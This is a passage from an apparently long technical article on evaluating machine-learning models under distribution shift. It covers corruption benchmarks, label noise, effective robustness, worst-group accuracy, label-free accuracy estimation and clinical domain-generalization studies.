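- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
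- weather and light: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes in five levels of severity, and the correct label stays the same at every level. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because a model can learn to handle one kind of blur and still fail on another. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning.

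Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=100\times\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The average over the 15 kinds is the mean corruption error, or mCE, which is 100 for AlexNet by definition. A second score, relative mCE, subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it measures only the added errors. ResNet-50, a much better classifier, had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on damaged images, but the damage raised its error rate by slightly more than it raised AlexNet's.

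Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions at roughly their real-world frequency, but their mean corruption error (mCE) weights all 15 corruption types equally. For a model used with a camera inside a warehouse, errors on snow therefore count as much as errors on motion blur.

The best scores have since improved greatly. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 for the DINOv3 image model, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2, and, among strong rivals, 22.7 for PEcore and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. Weaker models remain in use, though. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP averages only 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C (higher is better, unlike mCE), ranging from 13% under Gaussian noise to 55% under changed brightness. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang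 and colleagues (2026) found that six models from OpenAI and Meta were generally not robust to everyday edits such as compression and changes in brightness.

The meaning of the good scores is less clear. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that photographs on the web are often blurred or compressed, so training on them already exposes a model to many of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They built a replacement with six deliberately strange distortions. One rebuilds the picture using smaller pictures as tiles, and another pastes stickers over it.

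Fifty-eight models and 19 people sorted the distorted images into 16 categories. The best model clearly beat the best person on three of the distortions and was about level on the other three, although people did better than every model on the strongest version of one of them.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned one model as a reference on training images with the same distortions, to check whether the distorted images still contained enough information. Accuracy rose from 25% to 67% on the sticker images and from 45% to 81% on the tiled ones, so much of the original loss came from the model's unfamiliarity with the distortions. With a checkerboard of light and dark squares, accuracy rose only from 88% to 98%, because little had been lost.

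A corruption is unlikely to be both common in real use and new to a model trained on web images, because the common ones are probably in its training data. ImageNet-C is still informative for a buyer who wants to know whether a model can cope with blurred photographs, even if the model has seen blur before. LAION-C is the better test for a researcher who wants to know how a model handles unfamiliar corruptions. Neither benchmark establishes how well the model will handle natural shifts.

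It is also hard to judge by eye how much an alteration to an image will lower a model's accuracy. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 models that answer questions about images, using 49 kinds of alteration in 133 settings. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly depend on the picture, strong darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, but mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The largest drops, of up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortion.

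Turning the picture upside down lowered performance more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest severity. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because the benchmark keeps the original answers. Flipping a picture can change the right answer to a question about which object is on top, and inverting its colours, which lowered the score by 10.1 points, can do the same for a question about colour.

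The same study shows why a small drop can be misleading. Saxena and colleagues also ran every test without images. For one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, removing the images lowered the score by 48.2 points on MMBench but only 7.1 on MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions. The worst drop from any alteration was 26.3 points on MMBench, about half the drop from removing the images. On MMMU-Pro it was only 7.4 points, but that was more than the drop from removing the images.

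### Wrong labels in training and in testing

Wrong labels in the training data harm the model. Suppose someone flips each yes-or-no label with probability $r$, regardless of the case. A true probability $p$ of "yes" then appears in the data as $r+(1-2r)p$. With $r=0.4$, cases with a 90% chance of disease appear to have a 58% chance, and cases with a 10% chance appear to have a 42% chance. The order is unchanged, so a model with unlimited data could still rank patients correctly. But the gap between the two groups shrinks from 80 percentage points to 16, so a model needs far more cases to detect it. The predicted probabilities will also be wrong wherever the labels are clean.

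Labelling mistakes that depend on the case are worse than random ones. If the radiologists who labelled the training scans tended to miss small tumours, the model will learn to miss them too, however many scans it is trained on.

Wrong training labels can change the ranking of methods, although Wiles and colleagues found that they had little effect on it. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares chest X-ray classifiers that start from different pretrained networks. The table shows their AUC with clean training labels and with 40% artificial label noise.

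| Starting network | Clean labels | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.903 | 0.779 |
| DINOv2 | 0.890 | 0.803 |
| Network trained on ImageNet | 0.864 | 0.807 |

The networks' ranking on clean labels reverses completely when the labels are noisy. The losses also varied by condition. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the DINOv3 classifier lost 33.9 points and the ImageNet one only 1.2, so a few conditions may account for much of the average. Still, a hospital with unreliable labels might do better with the network that scores worst on clean ones.

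Wrong labels in the test data leave the model alone and distort the measurement. If a model's true accuracy on a yes-or-no task is $a$, and a share $r$ of the test labels are wrong independently of the model's mistakes, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-r)+(1-a)r.$$

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time both at the hospital where it was trained and at a new one, but 2% of the test labels are wrong at the first and 10% at the second. Its measured accuracy will be 93.2% at the first hospital and 86% at the second. The apparent drop of 7.2 points comes entirely from the difference in label errors.

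Scoring a reference model on the same test cases largely guards against this. If the reference model's true accuracy at the new hospital is also 95%, it too will score 86%, and the comparison will correctly show no loss. If it is more accurate, the measured gap will be smaller than the true one, because the label noise multiplies every gap by $1-2r$. A true gap of 5 points would appear as 4.

The formula fails when the model and the labeller make the same mistakes. Suppose one radiologist labelled both the training and the test scans and was wrong about 10% of them. A model that copied this radiologist perfectly would score 100% while being right 90% of the time, and a more accurate model would score lower.

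Something similar may have happened on ImageNet. On the original validation labels, DINOv3 scored 88.4%, behind SigLIP 2 at 89.1% and PEcore at 89.3%. On ReaL, a cleaner set of labels for ImageNet, DINOv3 scored 90.4%, SigLIP 2 90.5% and PEcore 90.4%. The lead SigLIP 2 and PEcore had on the original labels therefore probably came more from the labels than from better object recognition.

### Reproducing a fault when there are no new labels

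After deployment, there may be no recent labels at all, good or bad. Leest and colleagues try to estimate a model's current performance anyway, by correcting separately for population changes and for faults in the recorded features. Their method needs labelled data from an earlier period and logs that show which faults have occurred. It has three steps:

1. Reproduce the fault in the labelled data. If a table join now fails for half of all users, blank the affected features for a random half of the earlier users and fill the gaps as the live system does.
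2. Weight the earlier cases to match the current population, using only features that the fault has not affected.
3. Run the model on these altered, weighted cases and score it against their known labels.

The first step is equivalent to adding noise to the exact measurements. Testers then estimate how much fixing a fault would help by repeating the test without that one fault and comparing the scores.

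An experiment with their music-service example shows what happens when a method assumes the wrong cause of the shift. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, while optimal transport assumes that only the recorded features have changed and so matches new cases to earlier ones. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.

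| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works for the kind of change it was designed for, but does worse than no correction when the other kind occurs. When both kinds occurred together, making no correction worked best of the three options.

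Leest and colleagues ran their main tests on 12 TableShift tasks and three time-ordered datasets covering subscription renewals, trip durations and loan defaults. They injected six kinds of fault, including missing values, out-of-date features and changed category codes, so they knew the true effect of each. With missing data in the subscription task, the estimated F1 score was off by an average of 11.2 points when assuming no change, 9.9 with importance weighting, 15.7 with optimal transport and 6.8 with the combined method. On the TableShift tasks, the average errors were 4.8, 4.0, 12.2 and 2.6 points, in the same order.

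The combined method was best in most comparisons, but with missing data in the loan task, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1. An estimate with an error of 6.8 points is also too imprecise to reveal a modest decline.

The estimates of repair gains look more useful. Accounting for the current population made them more accurate in every combination of dataset, fault type and measure. In a simulated 12-week deployment of the subscription model, a join failed for many users in one week. An engineer who went by the size of the fault would have fixed the join first, but that would have gained little, and correcting a payment code would have gained the most.

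These results come from controlled experiments in which the researchers created the faults themselves. The main experiments also assumed that every fault was identified in the logs. When four faults occurred together, the estimates got worse as the method had information about fewer of them, and no experiment covered faults misidentified in the logs. The missing values were also chosen at random, whereas a real join might fail mostly for new customers, who may be more likely to leave.

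The method also assumes that the unaffected features capture whatever has changed about the population. In week 8 of the simulated deployment, the model's performance fell sharply as the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled from the week before. The method missed this drop, which occurred in the original data without any injected fault.

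## How the loss under shift is scored

Suppose a model scores 90% on new cases from its source and 70% on the target. A reference model trained on the same number of target cases scores 75% on the target. By the split introduced earlier, 15 of the 20 points lost are due to a harder target and 5 to the training sample. A developer without the reference model might pay for better data hoping to recover all 20 points, when only 5 were available.

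### What the split assumes

As with INCONVENIENT, unequal sample sizes would distort the comparison. A reference model with too few training cases or poor tuning would score lower, and the split would wrongly attribute the lower score to the target.

The split also treats 75% as the best score the target allows, although another kind of model might do better. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Other researchers later rebuilt its test set, following the original procedure closely, and classifiers scored lower on the rebuilt versions. Models trained only on ImageNet, whose training gave them no advantage on either test set, also scored lower, but by a smaller amount. Part of the loss therefore seems to come from the new images being harder for current models, though not for people,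 who score about the same on both sets.

Koh and colleagues considered target-only reference models impractical for WILDS because such models need so many labelled target cases. Where possible, they trained on a mixture of source and target data instead, as in the test with one slide from the fifth Camelyon17 hospital. For the wildlife photographs, they relied on the raw drop. This is reasonable because the camera traps were split at random between training and testing, so the test cameras should be no harder on average.

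Almost all of the drop in score under shift can come from the target cases being harder. *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (2022) trained networks to reconstruct images from incomplete measurements, gradually increasing the share of target data in training. The added target data substantially improved the target score under four natural shifts, but made almost no difference when the target was filtered to contain difficult cases.

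When target labels are too few to train a reference model, they may still be enough for a different split. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate the effect of a new mix of inputs from the effect of a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. An invented example with two kinds of case shows how it works:

| | Share of source | Share of target | Error at source | Error at target |
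|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 80% | 20% | 5% | 18% |
| Kind B | 20% | 80% | 30% | 33% |
| Overall | | | 10% | 30% |

Cai and colleagues compare the two places on a shared mix of inputs, which favours cases that are common in both:

$$p_{\text{shared}}(x)\propto\frac{p_S(x)\,p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)}.$$

Here the shared mix is half A and half B. Moving from the source mix to the shared mix while keeping the source error rates raises the error from 10% to 17.5%. Switching to the target error rates then raises it to 25.5%, and moving to the target mix raises it to 30%. The changed mix thus accounts for 12 of the 20 percentage points of added error, and the changed relation accounts for 8.

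Better training data might not recover those 8 points, because no training sample will help if outcomes at the target are simply more random. The split is more useful for choosing a remedy. Cai and colleagues describe a model that predicts who has a job, with an accuracy of 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. If Maryland just has more of the people the model already predicts poorly for, reweighting the old data may help. If people with the same recorded traits are more or less likely to have a job in Maryland than in West Virginia, the developer needs new labels or new features.

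### Effective robustness and accuracy on the line

Comparing a model with other models takes less work than comparing it with a reference trained on the target. Taori and colleagues start with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% at the source to 75% at the target, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second scores one point higher on the target but loses 14 points, while the first loses 5. Models that do better on the source usually do better on the target too, so neither the target score nor the drop measures robustness separately from general accuracy.

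Taori and colleagues therefore fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across many ordinary models. A model's effective robustness is its height above that curve:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_T(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_S(f)\big),\qquad \operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b.$$

The logit of an accuracy $x$ is $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If $w=1$ and $b=-1$, the shift divides those odds by about 2.7. The curve then predicts 60% accuracy under shift for a model with 80% source accuracy, 77% for one with 90%, and 97% for one with 99%. The expected drop therefore shrinks from about 20 points to 13 and then to 2 as source accuracy rises, without any gain in effective robustness. The first of the two models described earlier is 15 points above the curve, and the second is 1 point below it.

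In tests of 204 ImageNet models, the curve was fitted to 78 ordinary ones. Among the more accurate models, those above the curve were mainly ones trained on much more data, but they exceeded it by at most about 2 points on a rebuilt ImageNet test set. One model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the curve.

A model can also gain effective robustness by losing accuracy on the source data. On a test with neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial changes were on average 6.7 points above the curve, but for one common network this training lowered target accuracy by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in target accuracy relative robustness, and argue that a useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

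Miller and colleagues found that the relation holds for many kinds of model and several kinds of shift. On one rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, a straight line fitted to 1,060 models, including neural networks, logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods, had an $R^2$ of 0.997. For satellite images from later years, $R^2$ was 0.984. Training on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the data, moved models along the line but not off it. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) likewise reports that changing the size of the training set doesn't affect effective robustness if the training distribution stays the same.

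Miller and colleagues plot accuracies on a probit scale, which is very similar to the logit scale. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probit of an accuracy is $\Phi^{-1}$ of it. They also offer a simple model of why the points form a line. Two equally common classes have normally distributed inputs in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has source accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$. The shift moves the centre from $\mu$ to $a\mu+c\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and multiplies the spread by $k$. Substituting these values gives

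$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_T)=\frac{a}{k}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S)+\frac{c}{k\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $a/k$. The second is tiny when $d$ is large, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given $\theta$. The argument requires $\Delta$ to be independent of the classifier. If pretraining data contain information about the shift, a pretrained model can be above the line.

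This explanation may be too simple. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) finds that two straight segments on ordinary axes fit 66 ImageNet models as well as one line on probit axes. The linear trend also has exceptions, including Camelyon17. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that the relation stays curved even on probit axes for datasets with spurious correlations.

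Effective robustness has a more basic limitation in tests of biased samples. If every model trains on the same biased sample and their performance drops equally, they all fall on one line and have an effective robustness of zero. The measure can identify a method that handles the sample unusually well, but a reference model is needed to measure how much performance is lost by training on that sample.

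### Which models set the line

Effective robustness also depends on which source test set and baseline models the experimenter picks. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web photographs. The CLIP models seemed more robust when source accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet classifiers seemed more robust when it was measured on a YFCC test set.

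A model tends to score lower on a source test that doesn't match its own training data. The line then predicts a low target score, which the model easily beats. Shi and colleagues correct for this by predicting target accuracy from both source tests at once:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y)=w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b.$$

They also compared ImageNet models with CLIP models they trained on LAION, another web collection. The apparent advantage of the LAION models fell from an average of 5.96 points to zero. On artistic renderings of ImageNet objects, adding the second source test raised $R^2$ from 0.216 to 0.982.

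The correction requires knowing what every model was trained on, so it can't be applied to models with secret training data. A few models kept an advantage after the correction. Publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION averaged 22.6 points above the single-test line and still averaged 1.3 points above the two-test prediction. On the artistic renderings, they averaged 7.5 points above the two-test prediction.

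Other researchers choose the baseline differently. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses only models trained from scratch, to measure what pretraining adds, and first checks that these models fall on a line. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) compares gains with the scatter of the baseline models around their fitted curve. By that standard, most methods it tested helped on ImageNet but not on the WILDS wildlife photographs or Camelyon17.

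A line that fits a wide range of models may still be little use for choosing between models with similar source accuracy. Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested 3,000 variants of one type of image model. Variants with source accuracies within about 1.4 points of each other differed by an average of 3.8 points on shifted data, and by up to 11.85 points on one shift.

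### Averages and worst groups

A model can have high overall accuracy and still fail completely on a small group. Suppose all images come from two hospitals, with 98% of tumour images from one and 98% of healthy images from the other. A model that predicts the diagnosis from the hospital alone is right 98% of the time. Diagnosis and hospital define four groups, and the model classifies every image correctly in two of them and incorrectly in the other two. Its average-group accuracy, which counts all groups equally, is 50%, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

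In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained image classifiers on samples with this 98-to-2 imbalance. They also used a naturally unbalanced set of ovarian follicles, in which size is a misleading sign of maturity. The validation data had the same bias as the training data.

| Task (misleading feature) | Overall accuracy, validation | Average-group accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, test |
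|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Tumour tissue (hospital) | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Blond hair (sex) | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Follicle maturity (size) | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

Average-group accuracy and worst-group accuracy can rank methods differently. In the tumour task, training on altered copies of the images gave an average-group accuracy of 78.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 45.9%. Removing the misleading feature from the network's internal representation gave 72.1% and 62.6%. A hospital that treats mostly patients from the neglected group would probably prefer the second method.

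Worst-group scores are unstable because the worst group is often small. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the test has $n$ cases from it, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The hair-colour test had 165 blond men, so an accuracy near 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. One correction method appeared to lower worst-group accuracy there from 38.2% to 35.8%, which is four fewer people classified correctly.

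Taking the lowest score also biases the result downward. If a model is 80% accurate on each of four groups and is tested on 20 cases from each, the lowest of the four measured scores will average about 71%. The bias grows with more groups or fewer cases per group.

### How tuning can spoil the test

Choosing the best of many scores has the opposite bias. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings that all have a true target accuracy of 70%, and scores each on 200 target cases. Each score has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the errors are independent, the best setting will appear to reach about 76%. Reporting that number would understate the 20-point drop in the opening example by almost a third.

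Scoring the chosen setting on fresh target cases removes the optimistic bias that comes from tuning and scoring on the same cases. But a developer who tunes on target data can still learn from its labels which features to trust, so even an unbiased final score wouldn't apply to a developer who had only the biased sample.

Delzer and Bender kept target data out of tuning, which proved difficult. Except for the follicle set, each dataset had 200 validation cases, with only two from each neglected group. A model can get both right by luck, and a better model can get one wrong because the case is unusual. Average-group accuracy on the validation data consistently overestimated test accuracy, and it was sometimes highest for the wrong setting. In one version of the hair-colour task, the validation score was highest when the correction was applied at the first layer of the network, but the test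 score was highest at the sixth. On the follicle set, the chosen setting scored 76.6% on the test, and changing one choice would have raised that to 81.1%.

Delzer and Bender point out that in many earlier studies, the validation data had plenty of cases from the neglected groups. Those studies measured what a method can do when someone has already found and labelled the groups. When Delzer and Bender used software to guess the group labels for the follicles, validation scores became almost useless for predicting test scores.

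Information about the target can also enter through the correction. The method that trains on altered images ranked first on average-group accuracy in six of nine comparisons. An expert is supposed to label those images, but Delzer and Bender used a model trained on balanced data instead. This is a reasonable simulation of a hospital that can pay an expert, but the comparison with the other methods is not quite even, because most of them had only the biased sample and group labels.

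### Estimating the score without target labels

When there are no target labels, some methods estimate accuracy from the model's behaviour on target cases. One uses confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. It sets a threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's source accuracy, then uses the share of target cases above the same threshold as the estimate. For a model with 90% source accuracy, the threshold is set so that 90% of source cases exceed it. If 74% of target cases exceed it, the estimated target accuracy is 74%.

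Another method measures how often pairs of models give the same answer at the source and at the target, which requires no labels. It fits a line to these agreement rates and assumes that accuracy follows the same line. This fails if the models share a mistake. For example, two models that both rely on a hospital's stain colour will agree and both be wrong.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They scored each method on how well it ranked the models, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relation and −1 is a reversed ranking. The table shows some of the results.

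| Dataset | Shift | Confidence threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| RxRx1 | New experimental batches | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| iWildCam | New camera traps | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert | Ill women only | 0.05 | −0.53 |

The confidence threshold method exceeded 0.7 on 19 of the 29 datasets, and the agreement method did on 20. No method exceeded 0.7 on iWildCam, on another set of wildlife photographs, or on blond men in a dataset of celebrity faces. Yu and colleagues suggest that models have learned to link blond hair with women and therefore confidently reject blond men. The methods they tried worked much better on single categories of ordinary objects, where there was no strong spurious correlation.

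The method failed on Waterbirds, where its rank correlation was −0.96. It compares the mix of answers on the target with the mix of true labels at the source, and treats a large difference as a sign of low accuracy. The target contained only waterbirds photographed over land, while most birds at the source were landbirds. A perfect model would answer "waterbird" every time and so score very poorly by this measure.

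No method can work for every shift, because unlabelled inputs cannot reveal a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, as with the teaching hospital's records. If a model is 85% accurate at one clinic and 65% at another with the same distribution of scans, any method that uses only the model and the scans will be at least 10 points off for one of them. Each method therefore needs an assumption about what stays the same. Ulichney and Coston's estimator assumes that $P(Y\mid X)$ does, and the confidence method assumes that the link between confidence and accuracy does.

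A method could also rank every model correctly while overestimating each one's accuracy by 20 points. Such a method would be little help to a hospital with only one model to assess. By labelling just 100 randomly chosen target cases, the hospital could estimate that model's accuracy with a margin of error of about 9 points, whatever kind of shift had occurred.

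## Whether results on one shift predict results on another

A developer who doesn't yet know where customers will use a model has no deployment cases to label, and must rely on results from some other shift, such as blurred photographs or another hospital's records. How useful those results are depends on what the developer wants to know.

### Three claims about a new shift

A test result could support any of three claims about a different shift:

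- **Level:** the model will score about as well there as it did on the test.
- **Ranking:** the models that did better on the test will do better there.
- **Effect of a method:** a training method that raised the test score will raise the score there.

Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. Suppose an experimenter trains a small and a large network, each with and without a method meant to make it robust.

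| Model | Constructed test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 40% |
| Small, with the method | 56% | 39% |
| Large | 70% | 60% |
| Large, with the method | 76% | 59% |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.94, almost entirely because the larger network scores higher in both. The test is therefore a reliable way to choose between the small and the large network here. But the test scores are 10 to 17 points too high, and the method that seems to add 6 points actually lowers the score by 1.

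Time splits gave the closest estimates of accuracy on later drug compounds. Most of the studies below are about rankings or methods rather than levels of accuracy.

### What a constructed test has to get right

One premise of using a constructed test as a forecast is that the constructed shift causes the same kind of failure as the real one. Blurring a photograph by computer probably does much the same damage as a shaky camera, but it has little in common with moving to a country where the buildings look different. Predicting the level of performance also requires the two shifts to be about equally severe.

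For a test to predict performance in real use, models must also differ on it for the same reasons that they differ in real use. Models that do well on source data tend to do well on most things, so two unrelated tests can rank them in the same order. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which alters images by adjustable amounts, found that larger models lost less accuracy. Once it controlled for source accuracy, the number of parameters no longer explained the gain. Effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what source accuracy predicts, is therefore a stricter basis for comparison than the raw score.

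The last premise is that the relation holds for new models, including those developed with the test in mind. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on brightened or blurred images was among the better predictors of robustness to some natural shifts. However, training models on such images improved that accuracy but produced no substantial effective robustness to those shifts. This premise matters most for claims about methods, because every new method produces a new kind of model.

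### Damaged images and natural shifts

In the largest early test of these premises, Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness often transfers little or not at all from synthetic to natural shifts. They tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique to increase robustness, in 213 conditions that included 38 kinds of image corruption, adversarial changes and seven natural shifts. Among the models with such a technique or with extra training data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test set. For resistance to adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05.

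The correlation is low partly because there was little robustness on ImageNetV2 to predict. The more accurate models exceeded the curve there by at most 2 points, and with 10,000 test images, chance alone moves a score by about half a point. The result is good evidence that robustness to corruptions brings no large gain on ImageNetV2, but 0.24 is an imprecise estimate of how closely the two are related.

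Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They invented DeepAugment, a training method that distorts training images by passing them through a second network with randomly scrambled internal workings. The images remain recognisable. The table shows a standard network's error rates with and without DeepAugment.

| Test | Ordinary training | DeepAugment |
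|---|---|---|
| Simulated blur | 65% | 55% |
| Real blurry photographs | 58.7% | 54.2% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 63.9% | 57.8% |
| Shopfronts in France | 56.7% | 59.1% |

Synthetic distortions in training therefore helped on two natural shifts. Every method that helped on simulated corruptions also helped on 1,000 real blurry photographs, but the size of the improvement on simulated corruptions was a poor guide to the size of the improvement on the photographs. Combining DeepAugment with a similar method, AugMix, cut the error rate by 20 percentage points on simulated blur but by only 7 on real blur.

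The shopfront test trained networks on street photographs from the United States, Canada and Mexico. With ordinary training, they misclassified 27.2% of new shopfronts from those countries. The error rate rose to only 28.6% on photographs from an older camera but doubled on those from France, and no method helped much. DeepAugment also did worse than ordinary training on the familiar shopfronts, so its poor result in France is not specific to the shift. On photographs of clothing that varied in size, viewpoint and zoom, no method gained much beyond what its source accuracy explained. Basart and colleagues suggest that robustness is several properties, which a single score cannot describe.

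### Why the two studies disagree

The difference in scoring does not seem to explain the disagreement. Taori and colleagues control for source accuracy, but combining DeepAugment with AugMix barely changed the error rate on ordinary photographs, from 7.9% to 8.0%, while cutting it by 10.7 points on the renditions. Taori and colleagues tested the same combination on the renditions and found a similar gain, an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

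They differ mainly in which natural shifts they emphasise. ImageNetV2 was collected with a procedure meant to match the original, so its photographs have much the same textures. Renditions such as paintings and toys have quite different textures, and training on distorted images makes a network rely less on texture. The first premise is therefore more plausible for renditions than for ImageNetV2.

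The two groups also asked different questions. Taori and colleagues asked whether an average score on corruptions predicts natural robustness in general, and found that it mostly doesn't. Basart and colleagues asked whether synthetic methods ever help on natural shifts, and one clear case is enough to show that they do. A corruption test seems to give developers reasonable evidence about how a system will handle changes in texture and fine detail, but poor evidence about how it will perform in another country.

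A better choice of corruptions might improve the prediction. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others, and gives a procedure for building better ones. Researchers still need to test a new selection on natural shifts that weren't used to choose it, because it could otherwise look good by luck, like the best of 20 tuned settings in the previous section.

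### Faster progress on the tests than in people's homes

Even when a test ranks models correctly, rising scores can exaggerate progress. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) tested nearly 100 image models on standard robustness tests and on GeoDE and Dollar Street, two collections of household objects photographed around the world. Accuracy improved by an average of 62.75% on the standard tests, 33.5% on GeoDE, and 18.9% on Dollar Street. For the same gain on ImageNet, accuracy rose up to 2.5 times as much on the standard tests as on the geographic ones.

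Rates of progress depend on how the test was built. ImageNet-A contains only images that one particular network got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that for models better than that network, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Progress on such a test is fast partly because accuracy starts so low.

The same caution applies to the finding that accuracy gaps between regions of the world more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. Suppose a weak model gets 10% of objects right in one region and 6% in another, and a strong model gets 70% and 57%. The gap grows from 4 points to 13, but the ratio between the odds of a correct answer in the two regions is about the same for both models. The remaining gaps of 7 to 20 points matter to users regardless of how they arose.

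### Planted and real shifts in hospital data

When results differ between studies, the cause could be the data, the models or the shift. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) avoided much of this problem by testing natural and constructed shifts in one framework. It compared ordinary training with seven methods meant to help a model perform well at hospitals absent from its training data.

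In one natural shift, the models learned to predict deaths from the intensive-care records of patients in three regions of the United States and were tested on patients in the South. In the other, they were trained on chest X-rays from American hospitals and tested on X-rays from a hospital abroad.

For the constructed shifts, Zhang and colleagues altered this data in several ways. In one shift, they gave the intensive-care models an extra feature, which was a copy of the outcome with some values flipped. In the strongest version, the feature matched the outcome for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions but only 10% in the South. In another shift, they created a biased sample by selectively dropping patients. Among those who remained, 60–80% of men and 5–15% of women died in the training regions, compared with 10% of men and 50% of women in the South. The models did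 not receive patients' sex as an input.

The table gives the AUC for ordinary training and for whichever of the seven methods did best on that test.

| Test | Ordinary training | Best of seven methods |
|---|---|---|
| Natural: deaths in the South | 0.879 | 0.876 |
| Natural: eight X-ray findings | 0.862 | 0.857 |
| Natural: pneumonia on X-rays | 0.718 | 0.756 |
| Constructed: strong planted clue | 0.305 | 0.400 |
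| Constructed: moderate planted clue | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| Constructed: biased sample, deaths | 0.766 | 0.782 |
| Constructed: biased sample, pneumonia | 0.640 | 0.653 |

The right-hand column overstates how well the methods did, because it reports the best of seven scores each time. Even so, the only large gain was with the strong planted clue, and there the best method still ranked patients worse than guessing would. In the constructed test with the biased sample, much as on the real X-rays, the methods offered little reliable improvement. The gain on pneumonia was smaller than the 0.053 by which ordinary training varied between runs.

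The first row shows that a natural shift may not hurt performance. A reference model trained on patients from the South scored 0.852, no better than the model trained elsewhere. Moving to the South therefore did no measurable harm, so this test cannot show whether any method protects against harm.

The choice of validation data mattered more than the choice of training method. The main results above used validation data from the training regions. When Zhang and colleagues instead tuned on a separate group of patients for whom the strong clue was right only half the time, the score for ordinary training rose from 0.305 to 0.678, about four times the gain from the best method.

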